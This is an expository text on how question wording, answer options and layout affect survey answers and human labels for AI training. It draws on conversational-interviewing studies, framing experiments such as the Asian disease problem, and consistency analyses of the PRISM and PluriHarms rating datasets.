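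In her first interview, one respondent said that five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college who came back for the summer. The interviewer asked how many she would say lived there, and she stayed with five. In the second interview, a different interviewer explained that people living away at school did not count, and she changed her answer to four.

Respondents changed their answers between interviews 11.0% of the time when both interviews were standardized, and 21.8% of the time when the second was conversational. The first figure reflects ordinary inconsistency, such as lapses of memory. The difference, about one answer in nine, is the best available estimate of how often these questions led to a wrong answer that an explanation could fix. Without the standardized group, the researchers might have attributed twice as many changes to misunderstanding as it caused. Some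 of the 12% for the cigarette question may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, though people are probably more consistent about 100 cigarettes than about five years of household expenses.

To check whether the changed answers were more accurate, the researchers also asked everyone who reported a purchase to list what they had bought. In the standardized interviews, 57% of the listed items met the official definitions, compared with 95% in the conversational interviews. When people in conversational interviews switched from no to yes, 90% of the items they added met the definitions. When they switched from yes to no, only 21% of the items they dropped had met them. In standardized interviews both figures were close to half, as one would expect if people were changing their answers more or less at random.

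The 95% may overstate how well people understood. Conversational interviewers could discuss each item, so some lists may have matched the definitions because the interviewer had checked them. The interviewers also told respondents at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this warning from the effect of the explanations.

Explanations changed only about 11% of answers, although 43% of listed purchases were wrong. One reason for the gap is that the lists cover only people who said yes to a purchase question. Another is that a wrong item doesn't always change the answer, since someone who bought a sofa and a lamp will say that she bought furniture whether or not lamps count.

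### Can better wording do the same job?

Explaining takes time, and the median conversational interview lasted nine minutes, compared with five for the standardized one. In a sample of transcripts, the answer did not change after 76% of the conversational interviewers' departures from the script. Putting the explanation into the question would take less time and should work for some questions. Conrad and Schober counted 139 misunderstandings of a question about moving expenses. In 68 of them, most of the people involved had included the cost of transporting themselves, and in another 62 they had included do-it-yourself costs such as truck rental. The researchers suggest that adding "professional" and "not including your own transportation costs" to the question might have prevented 130 of the 139.

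They are less hopeful about the questions on furniture and home repairs, where the misunderstandings were scattered. The definition of furniture has 26 parts, and people had trouble with 23 of them. A question that addressed them all would be too long to follow. The same problem affects AI systems, because a developer can fix a misreading that most users share by editing one sentence, but can't anticipate many different ones.

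However, the evidence for scattered misreadings is weaker than the count suggests, because the researchers also counted a valid purchase as a misunderstanding if someone listed it in only one of the two interviews. This rule accounts for 22 "misunderstandings" about sofas and 21 about beds. The respondents probably forgot the purchase or did not bother to list it twice, since it is hard to believe that so many of them doubted whether a sofa is furniture.

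### Why people do not ask

People mostly do not know when they are unsure, so a designer cannot simply offer help and wait for them to ask. In the transcripts from the national experiment, respondents in conversational interviews asked for an explanation on only 6 of 165 questions, although the interviewers had encouraged them to ask. Interviewers gave almost all of their explanations without being asked. In the laboratory, where the cases were stranger, respondents asked for an explanation in 47% of the complicated cases.

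Embarrassment and effort explain only part of this. When Conrad and Schober moved the laboratory task to a computer, respondents could get a definition with a click, and no interviewer was there to judge them. When told to check definitions to make sure they understood correctly, they clicked in 83% of complicated cases. When told only that definitions were available, they clicked in 23%, because the words looked familiar and they saw no reason to check them.

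People are more likely to check what a question means when a mistake would affect them. In another experiment, some participants answered a survey question about the number of bedrooms in a house, while others had to look up its rent in a table arranged by number of bedrooms. The second group asked for definitions in 47.7% of complicated cases, compared with 23.4% for the first. The file owner stood to lose her videos, but she did not know it, so she had no more reason to check than a survey respondent, who loses nothing by misreading a question.

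A hint that a familiar word has a technical meaning can prompt people to look up the definition, even if the hint is irrelevant to their case. Lind, Schober and Conrad asked people how many people live in a house, in a case where the answer depended on whether to count a child away at college. With the plain question, people clicked for the full definition 25.0% of the time. When the question also mentioned that live-in servants count, which was irrelevant to the case, they clicked 42.7% of the time. A sentence about students living away did not increase clicking, perhaps because it already told people whether to count the child.

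Respondents who do not ask for clarification may still show that they are struggling. In complicated cases they paused longer, said "um" more often, and described their situation ("I bought a floor lamp") when the interviewer needed a yes or a no. In a Dutch study of face-to-face conversational interviews, respondents looked away 28.3% of the time while giving answers that later proved unreliable, and 15.4% of the time while giving reliable ones. The interviewers usually glanced at them while this was happening, but did not explain more as a result.

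Interviewers may instead explain too much. In *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018) coded 111 recorded interviews from a face-to-face experiment in Germany, in which the conversational technique had again improved accuracy. The conversational interviewers seemed to explain terms even when respondents showed no sign of confusion. These explanations add time and may add cost, but some are probably unavoidable, because people who confidently misread a question don't appear confused. In the smoking interviews, some attempts to clarify a term failed, and others seemed to leave people with a worse understanding.

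### Interviews by machine

A computer could monitor respondents for signs of trouble without getting distracted. Researchers began testing this idea before the technology existed, by having a person secretly play recorded questions to respondents who thought they were talking to a machine. In one such study (Ehlen, 2005), the best clue was the delay before the respondent spoke. Explanations helped most after a very long or very short delay. Conrad and Schober interpret a very long delay as a sign of confusion and a very short one as a sign of overconfidence. A system that waited for hesitation would therefore miss overconfident respondents, and it would have treated the file owner's quick yes as a clear answer.

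Text and images can also help explain a question, and *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification* (Spiegelman and Conrad, 2025) examines clarification through more than one channel. Language models can now hold the kind of conversation that the earlier experimenters had to fake. A convincing trial of whether an AI interviewer improves understanding would need fictional cases with known answers, or a second interview compared with one in which the questions were not explained, as in the experiments with human interviewers. Longer answers or more satisfied respondents would not be enough, since people can enjoy a conversation and still misread the question. The trial would also have to check whether the AI's explanations were accurate. The human interviewers gave accurate definitions about 95% of the time, after an hour of training on the concepts.

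### Questions without an official answer

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts and behaviour, whereas AI developers often ask for opinions, such as which of two replies is better. People may misread opinion questions at least as often. Conrad and Schober report that, in the few studies available, people's interpretations of terms varied at least as much in attitude questions as in factual ones. Opinion surveys may therefore partly measure how people understood words such as "approve" or "often".

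The method is harder to apply to opinions. An agency can decide that lamps are not furniture and tell respondents so without changing what they bought. But if an interviewer explains what "abortion" or "happiness" means in an opinion question, the explanation may influence the opinion. Schober and colleagues also point out that some respondents may have had no opinion until someone asked.

AI systems ask some questions with a fixed meaning and others whose meaning may be left to the respondent. If an AI asks "Shall I clear these out?" and means permanent deletion, a designer could check whether people understood by asking again with that meaning made explicit and counting how many answers change, as the researchers did with the cigarette question. "Which reply is more helpful?" can be tested this way only if the developer has decided what "helpful" should mean. If the developer wants each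 labeller to apply their own idea of helpfulness, there is no standard definition to give them, and differences in interpretation may be part of the preference the system is meant to learn.

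## Experiments that change a question's wording

Researchers can test whether the wording of an opinion question affects the answers, even when the question has no standard definition. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly divide a sample in half and ask each half the question in different words. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold similar views, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be sampling error must come from the wording. This difference is called a wording effect. If both versions describe the same facts, it is also a framing effect.

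### What a gap between the halves shows

Donald Rugg published an early experiment of this kind in 1941. As Klein, Ratliff and colleagues recount in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, he asked half of his respondents whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. He asked the other half whether it should forbid them, and 46% said yes. Opposition to the speeches was 16 percentage points higher when the question used "allow" instead of "forbid".

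Each person answered only one version, so nobody knows who would have switched. But the two percentages do set a minimum. Let a be the share of people who would oppose the speeches only when asked about allowing them, f the share who would oppose them only when asked about forbidding them, and b the share who would oppose them either way. Then:

a + b = 62%

f + b = 46%

Subtracting gives a − f = 16%. The share of people whose answer depends on the wording is a + f, which equals 16% + 2f, so it is at least 16%, and exactly 16% only if f is zero. The figures would also fit a share of 92%, with 54% of people objecting only to allowing the speeches, 38% supporting only forbidding them, and 8% doing both. Few people probably hold such odd combinations of views, but the experiment can't rule them out.

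Careless answers hardly affect the gap between the results for two wordings, because careless people switch answers in both directions and the switches cancel out. In Conrad and Schober's national survey, some answers changed even between two standardized interviews, but a split ballot with identical wordings would have shown no systematic gap. The method therefore detects the systematic effect of wording but misses any misreadings that cancel out, so a gap of zero does not mean that everyone understood the two versions alike.

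Some writers also report Rugg's result as 75% against 54%, apparently because they leave out people who gave no opinion. This widens the gap to 21 points, but the minimum no longer follows from the gap, because the wording may affect who gives an opinion.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Schuman and Presser repeated Rugg's experiment in the 1970s and again found that fewer people would forbid the speeches than would decline to allow them. Klein and colleagues later retested 13 effects from psychology with 6,344 people in 36 samples, most of them American. Ten replicated consistently, including this one.

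The reason for the asymmetry is less certain. Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), notes that researchers commonly blame extreme connotations. On this account, forbidding sounds harsh, so people avoid saying yes to it. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) explains that the verb might affect either which attitude people find when they consult their views or how they fit that attitude to the answer options. Experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) suggest the latter, because people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb.

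Someone who dislikes speeches against democracy but doesn't want a law against them could reasonably say no both to forbidding them and to allowing them. If this is the usual explanation, respondents understood Rugg's questions well enough, and the mistake is treating "no, don't forbid them" as equivalent to "yes, allow them". A system that learns from such answers would need to estimate separately for each verb how likely people with a given attitude are to say yes.

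### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, shows a much larger effect. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. In 1985, 19.8% of respondents asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 65.2% of those asked about "assistance to the poor" (Rasinski, *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*). Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, found that the gap stayed between 38 and 47 points across 15 surveys and averaged 43.7. At least two in five Americans would therefore have answered differently if asked with the other wording.

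Older theories explained wording effects as persuasion, which should work best on people with little education or unsettled opinions. Rasinski argued that the words change what people think about. "Welfare" may call to mind wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" brings to mind people in real need. In support, he showed that wording also affected educated respondents. In 1984, 17.9% of college-educated respondents said that the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", compared with 51.0% for "solving the problems of big cities". The gap was smaller among people who had not finished high school (30.0% and 49.3%).

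This is evidence against a simple persuasion theory, but Rasinski acknowledged that he had not directly shown a change in meaning. Some of his results still look like persuasion. For example, changing "assistance to the poor" to "caring for the poor" raised the share saying "too little" from 64.1% to 69.6%, even though "caring" doesn't seem to introduce a new subject.

The welfare result is a wording effect but not clearly a framing effect. "Welfare" usually means particular government programmes, and someone can want more help for the poor while thinking those programmes are a bad way to provide it. Such a person could give different answers to the two questions without being inconsistent. A reader of the survey can be misled by taking the answer to one question as evidence about the other.

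Most small changes of wording in the survey mattered much less. Of the 11 pairs Smith examined, five had average gaps of less than 1.5 points. "The space exploration program" and "space exploration" differed by 0.1 points. The size of an effect can also change over time. "Halting the rising crime rate" drew more support than "law enforcement" by 16.7 points in 1987 but only 4.6 in 2004. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed that crime was no longer rising, though he had no way to test this. A developer who measures a wording effect once can't assume the same correction will work years later.

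### Scales that tell people what the question means

The answer options are part of the question too. In 1985, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. For one group, the lowest option was half an hour or less and the highest was anything over two and a half hours. For the other group, the lowest was two and a half hours or less and the highest was anything over four and a half. About 16% of the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38% of the second. This effect was another of the ten that Klein and colleagues replicated.

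Few people count their hours of television. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described a typical viewer, then placed themselves relative to it. Both groups probably understood "watching television" the same way, so the scale changed their estimates without changing what they took the question to mean.

The answer options can also change how people interpret a word in a question. In a 1988 experiment, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues asked people how often they felt really annoyed. Some chose from low-frequency options, such as once a year, and others from options for daily events. When the researchers asked for examples, people given the low-frequency options described more serious annoyances. Their interpretation was sensible by Grice's maxims, because a questioner who offers "less than once a year" is unlikely to be asking about slow queues. Similarly, if a developer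 asked users how often an assistant had made "a serious mistake", the options could determine whether users counted typing errors.

### The Asian disease problem

The most studied framing experiment is one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. They had to choose between two programmes. For half the participants, the options were:

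- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: there is a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people, and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

The others chose between:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die, and a two-in-three chance that all 600 people will.

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same programme. B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group chose A, the sure option, while only 22% of the second chose C. By the same arithmetic as before, at least half of the people would have chosen differently with the other wording.

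Tversky and Kahneman took this as a failure of description invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options. They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, while "die" suggests one at which everyone lives.

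Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives a typical estimate from their later work, in which the value of a gain of size x is proportional to x to the power 0.88. Saving 600 people is then worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of it is worth only 88% as much as saving 200 for certain. People should prefer the sure option. For losses, 600 deaths count as about 1.43 times as bad as 400, and a two-thirds chance of them is about 95% as bad as 400 certain deaths. People should now prefer the gamble. (This calculation leaves out the theory's separate rule for how people weigh probabilities.)

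Later experiments have mostly found a smaller but very reliable effect. Kühberger cites a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used similar problems. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports the choices people around the world made when given the problem during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

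| Study | Chose sure option, gain wording | Chose sure option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Meta-analysis, 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Global survey, 2020 | 66.2% | 36.5% | 29.7 |
| DeKay, four problems, standard wordings | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |

Selective publication doesn't seem to explain the result. Kühberger reports that a 2018 meta-analysis put the effect at about half a standard deviation after correcting for publication bias. Klein and colleagues pooled every sample, whatever it showed, and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed 88,181 responses to the pandemic survey from 47 countries. The effect was somewhat larger than in the study by Klein and colleagues, and smaller among people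 who already knew the problem. The survey recruited people through social media, so it can't show what whole countries think, but random assignment still makes the comparison between wordings fair.

### Did both groups answer the same question?

The effect counts as inconsistency only if both groups understood the options as Tversky and Kahneman did, which David Mandel doubts. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, and people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. Someone with $50 can truthfully tell a friend who needs to borrow $20 that she has $20. If participants read A as "at least 200 people will be saved" and C as "at least 400 people will die", then A is better than C, and choosing A but rejecting C is reasonable. This would be semantic drift, since the researchers meant exact numbers and the participants answered a question about minimums.

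When Mandel asked people how they had interpreted the numbers in a similar problem, 64% chose "at least". But they answered after choosing an option, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. Changing the wording avoids that risk. In another experiment, Mandel added "exactly" to the numbers. With the usual wording, 58% chose to save 200 people for certain, and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16.

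Each version had only about 38 participants, so sampling error alone could put the true gap with "exactly" anywhere from about −6 to 38 points, a range that includes both no effect and the full original effect. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among 250 students, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that "at least" readings produce most of the effect.

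Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state what happens to everyone, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Several small studies found that this eliminated the framing effect. DeKay tested this with 477 people, far more than in the earlier studies. With complete descriptions, 25.0% chose the gamble in the gain wording and 34.9% in the loss wording, a gap of 9.9 points, compared with 23.7 for the standard descriptions. Omitting part of each outcome therefore seems to cause more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

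Incomplete descriptions could have this influence even if nobody reads "200" as "at least 200". In the standard gain wording, the sure option mentions only something good, while the gamble mentions something good and something bad. In the loss wording, the sure option mentions only something bad. People may favour the option that sounds better. DeKay points out that, in their simplest versions, this explanation and the "at least" explanation make identical predictions about every combination of descriptions he tested.

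In those combinations, choices depended heavily on what the descriptions mentioned. When the sure option mentioned only that 400 people (or the equivalent number in other problems) would not be saved, and the gamble mentioned only the chance that everyone would be saved, 62.0% took the gamble, even though the question was about saving. When the sure option mentioned only the number who would not die, and the gamble mentioned only the chance that everyone would die, 20.7% took the gamble. This reverses the usual effect of gain and loss wordings. In the model that best explained the leftover 9.9 points, "400 people will not be saved" was less bad than "no people will be saved". This is plausible, and the model also fitted the two samples from the experiment DeKay was replicating, but he added it after planning the study, so it needs a test on new data.

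### What a speaker gives away by choosing a frame

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offer a different defence of the participants, arguing that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions. People tend to call a cup half full if it was empty before, and half empty if it was full. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that listeners use this pattern to guess the cup's history. Similarly, "200 people will be saved" may suggest that the speaker expected fewer survivors, which makes the programme sound like a success. Participants would then understand the numbers as the researchers meant them but also infer a recommendation that the researchers did not intend.

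A question's wording may change people's answers because they infer from it what the speaker thinks. The evidence for this is better for descriptions of a single thing, such as a cup or a pack of beef labelled 75% lean, than for the disease problem. To test it directly, researchers could tell participants that the wording was chosen by a coin toss. If participants believed this, they could no longer infer the speaker's view from the wording, and any remaining effect would need another explanation.

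Animal experiments suggest that inference about speakers is not the only possible cause of framing effects. Kühberger describes one in which researchers trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between four pellets for certain and an equal chance of two or six. They showed an effect like the human one, depending on whether four pellets was more or less than they expected, and they cannot have been interpreting a speaker's words. But the researchers changed what the birds experienced rather than how the options were described. The result therefore supports the idea of a reference point but does not show that the words "saved" and "die" create one in people.

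Kühberger concludes that framing research does not show human irrationality, because people have good reasons to pay attention to how others describe things. That seems too generous for now. Answers still differ between framings when the descriptions are complete, so missing information can't explain the whole effect, and no experiment described here shows that inferences about the speaker explain the rest. But prospect theory doesn't cover what people should infer when a description leaves something out, and DeKay's reversals depend on those inferences.

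The explanations have different remedies. If people fill in missing information, a system that asks them to choose should describe every option fully. If they read the wording as a recommendation, the system should make clear that it isn't one. If they understand everything but their preference itself depends on the description, better wording cannot reveal a preference independent of the description, because they don't have one.

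### When the right answer is not an option

Kühberger notes that Tversky and Kahneman did not let participants say that they were indifferent, and most later studies have not either. Someone who is indifferent between A and B must still pick one, and a slight difference in tone may determine her choice. If she would choose A in one version and D in the other, she has not contradicted herself, because she had no preference between the options. The people whose answers depended on the wording, at least 50% in the original experiment, may therefore include some who had no preference to distort.

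The Moral Machine website used forced choices on a much larger scale. It asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it could not avoid killing someone, and made them choose between two outcomes, such as killing an elderly pedestrian or a young one. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions and reported general preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They hoped the results would inform discussion of how machines should make moral decisions.

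A visitor who thought that a car should ignore gender could not say so when choosing between sparing a man and sparing a woman. Suppose that 90% of visitors think this and choose at random, while the other 10% always spare the woman. Women then survive in 55% of the choices. The result could also be 55% if every visitor leaned slightly towards sparing women. Designing a car to favour women would follow most visitors' wishes in the second case but go against them in the first.

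In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally, an option the original format lacked. Most people chose it for personal characteristics such as gender and social status. This is strong evidence that the original format hid a common view. The forced choices may still be meaningful, because the new option also changes the question. Equal treatment is a principle for the car's design, and it doesn't determine whom the car should hit when it must hit someone. Some people may also have chosen it to avoid an unpleasant decision. Which format is better depends on whether the question's designer wants to know what principle people endorse or what they would do if they had to choose.

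Labellers who must pick the better of two chatbot replies face a similar restriction. Unless they have a "tie" button like the one Christiano and colleagues provided, a learner can't easily distinguish whether they were indifferent between the replies or disagreed about which was better.

### Which wording matched the intended question?

If two wordings were meant to ask the same question, and everyone has a settled answer to it, then anyone who would answer the two wordings differently must be giving the wrong answer to one of them. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the gap between the results, and the worse wording must mislead at least half that share of people. For Rugg's questions, that minimum would be 8% of respondents. For the spending questions, it would be almost 22%, if a researcher had meant "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" to be interchangeable.

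The calculation doesn't show which wording is worse, and both may be bad. Averaging the answers doesn't help, because the truth may not lie halfway between them. The more detailed wording isn't always right either. People still chose differently between the detailed loss and gain versions of DeKay's problems, although both versions said what would happen to everyone.

In the file example, 62% of users said yes to "Shall I clear these out?", and 50% would say yes to a question that nobody misread. A developer who tested the two questions on random halves of the users would find a gap of 12 points, well below the 30% who misread the vague wording. The developer could not tell from the percentages alone whether the vague wording had misled people or the clearer one had scared off people who wanted to free up space. To find out, the developer would need evidence of what the users wanted, such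 as how many in each group later tried to recover the deleted videos.

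## Consistency tests on the human labels used to train AI

A consistency test gives the same person both versions of a question, unlike a split ballot, in which each person answers only one. The rater judges the same item twice, or two items that researchers consider equivalent, and the researchers count how often the judgements differ.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran such tests on two existing datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI assistant were, from 0 (as harmless as asking about today's weather in Seattle) to 100 (as harmful as asking how to traffic children across borders).

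### The same reply, scored again

One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules on burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same chatbot's identical replies to the same message differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points.

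They sorted these cases by hand. In 25, they concluded that the rater had no real preference, since they could think of no reason to like or dislike a routine greeting. In 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

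The sorting relies heavily on what the message was about, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges predictably ended up in the "no preference" group. The person who scored "Hi there!" may instead have read the scale in three different ways on different occasions. The reply deserves 100 if the question is whether anything is wrong with it, 50 if the question is whether it was better or worse than expected, and 10 if the question is whether it was useful. That would be semantic drift, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell it apart from having no opinion.

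The 44 cases also don't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked them for their large gaps. The paper reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar prompts she rated, but this figure probably combines inconsistent scoring with differences between the replies, because the researchers matched only the prompts. In the 136 pairs of conflicting scores they examined closely, the prompts were identical in 135 but the replies were identical in only 65. In the rest, the rater may have liked one reply more than the other.

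### Rewording a dangerous request

Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests that meant nearly the same thing. They found seven pairs using software that measures similarity in meaning. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which request was more harmful in each of the other four. For the equivalent pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

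| Pair judged equivalent | Average score, first request | Average score, second request | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor pair produced the most extreme result, with one person scoring the first request 100 and the second 0. The first request was for steps to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second was for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Boron absorbs neutrons, which slows the reactor.

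The two requests are similar but not the same. An engineer might consider the second more dangerous, because ignoring an alarm leaves the automatic shutdown working. Someone who knows little about reactors might worry more about the first, because getting the most power out of a plant sounds like a manager's ordinary goal. The 15-point difference in the averages could therefore reflect a difference that raters saw between the requests, rightly or wrongly. A score of 0 for disabling a reactor's shutdown system is harder to defend, and the rater who gave it probably misread the request or didn't know what it meant.

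The way Li and colleagues wrote the requests gives another reason for doubt. They had a language model turn each of 5,692 starting requests into 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Two similar requests in the final set may therefore be versions of the same starting request that the model wrote to differ in harm.

In the pair about apps, one person asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them". The other, who is studying penetration testing (attacking a system to test its security), asks for "the detailed steps" and gives no such reassurance. Yet when only one of two requests about self-injury included a similar reassurance, the researcher judged that request less harmful because of it. By the same rule, the app requests aren't equivalent either.

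The self-injury pair also suggests that raters and researchers may have understood the task differently. Both requests ask which common objects people use to hurt themselves, but in one the asker says she wants to avoid the risks. PluriHarms told raters to imagine that the assistant gives a helpful and accurate response. Taken literally, this makes the score depend on the effects of the answer, and the list of objects would be much the same whatever the asker's motive. About two thirds of raters scored the two requests within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues class these raters as "marginal" because they did not clearly separate the two requests, but these raters may have answered the question as written, while others judged the asker.

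Across all seven pairs, the paper counts 240 of 673 comparisons as inconsistent because the scores were at least 15 points apart. But in 106 of the 240, the rater gave the higher score to the request that the researcher considered more harmful, as the researchers thought raters should.

A more basic weakness is the lack of a control. Conrad and Schober could measure the effect of explanations only because they also interviewed some people twice without any. Here, nobody knows how many scores would have moved by more than 30 points if the wording had stayed the same. Even for the harmless Goldman Sachs requests, 5% of scores moved that much. Repeating some items with the same wording would provide a control, and comparing the changes on those items with the changes on reworded ones would isolate the effect of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label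 job would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

They also ran their own small survey, in which 15 people scored two pairs of requests and 15 chatbot replies. About 13% of the participants, which would be two people, changed a score by 15 points or more between equivalent requests. The average scores for the two versions of a request differed by 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people making large changes. Some of the rewording was in the question itself, which was "How much do you like this answer?" in one version and "How much do you prefer this response?" in another. This tests how a question's wording affects ratings more directly than the PluriHarms pairs, where only the request changed. But these two wordings may not be equivalent, because "prefer" suggests a comparison and there was only one reply to judge.

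### Which raters count as inconsistent

The paper claims that leaving out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. This analysis defines inconsistency differently. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into topics, such as privacy or child harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a topic. They divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied across random sets of requests of the same size. A high ratio counts as inconsistency.

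However, the requests within a topic were not equally harmful, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Suppose six requests concern child safety. Two openly ask for help with a crime, and four are ambiguous. A strict rater scores all six at 90, while a lenient one scores the two open requests at 90 and the others at 10. Each might repeat their own scores exactly a week later, but only the strict rater has a ratio of zero.

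Raters with below-median ratios scored requests 13.2 points higher than the others did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her average score was −.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements are systematically more permissive, but the example shows how the same pattern could arise among people whose judgements are perfectly stable.

The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In an appendix, the researchers say they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took their majority verdict, with a cut-off at a score of 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, whose ratios were lower, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the other half. These percentages add up to 18.6%, so the published figure may be their sum. If so, dropping the less consistent half changed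 only 11.3% of verdicts, and some of those would probably have changed if the researchers had dropped half the raters at random, since even a small change can alter the result of a close vote.

### Raters who misread a question consistently

As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, their tests cannot catch a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". Course material from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) distinguishes whether a label is correct and reliable from whether it reflects the concept the developer wants to measure. Consistency tests address only reliability. Forgetfulness, a slip of the hand or a real difference between two items can also make a rater fail, so a failed test does not prove drift.

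PluriHarms contains evidence that raters had stable standards of some kind. Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 one rater's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that rater's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average scores instead. If the differences between raters had been noise, a rater's own scores would not have helped. But the improvement doesn't show whether raters had different values or different ideas of what "harmful" covers. Li and colleagues favour personalised safety systems, which make sense if raters' values differ, but if raters read the question differently, a better question might remove some of the disagreement.

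To detect consistent misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, as survey designers do. They also suggest a statistical test for differential item functioning. Typically, researchers match people from two groups who answer most questions alike, then look for questions the two groups still answer differently. The test can't detect a misreading that both groups share.

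### Five layouts for the same task

Before researchers tested rewording, they found that the layout of a labelling screen could change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs, and three people labelled each tweet in each design. Everyone read the same definitions and could reread them at any time.

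| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

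The tweets were the same and each figure rests on about 9,000 labels, so the layout almost certainly caused the gap between 26.8% and 33.5%. The single screen let people tick both boxes, but some may have thought they should choose the better description. That would be drift, and it would explain why both rates were lowest in this design. Others may have ticked one box and moved on to save effort. People who went through their tweets twice applied the second label less often, whichever label it was, possibly because they were tired. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

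The size of such effects also varies. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about it second. In the later experiment, the nearest comparison is between the two designs with two screens per tweet, which differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each design. Some of the design's effect on the labels carried over to the models. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% on test labels from all the designs, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. The single-screen model's predictions also differed most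 from those of the other models.

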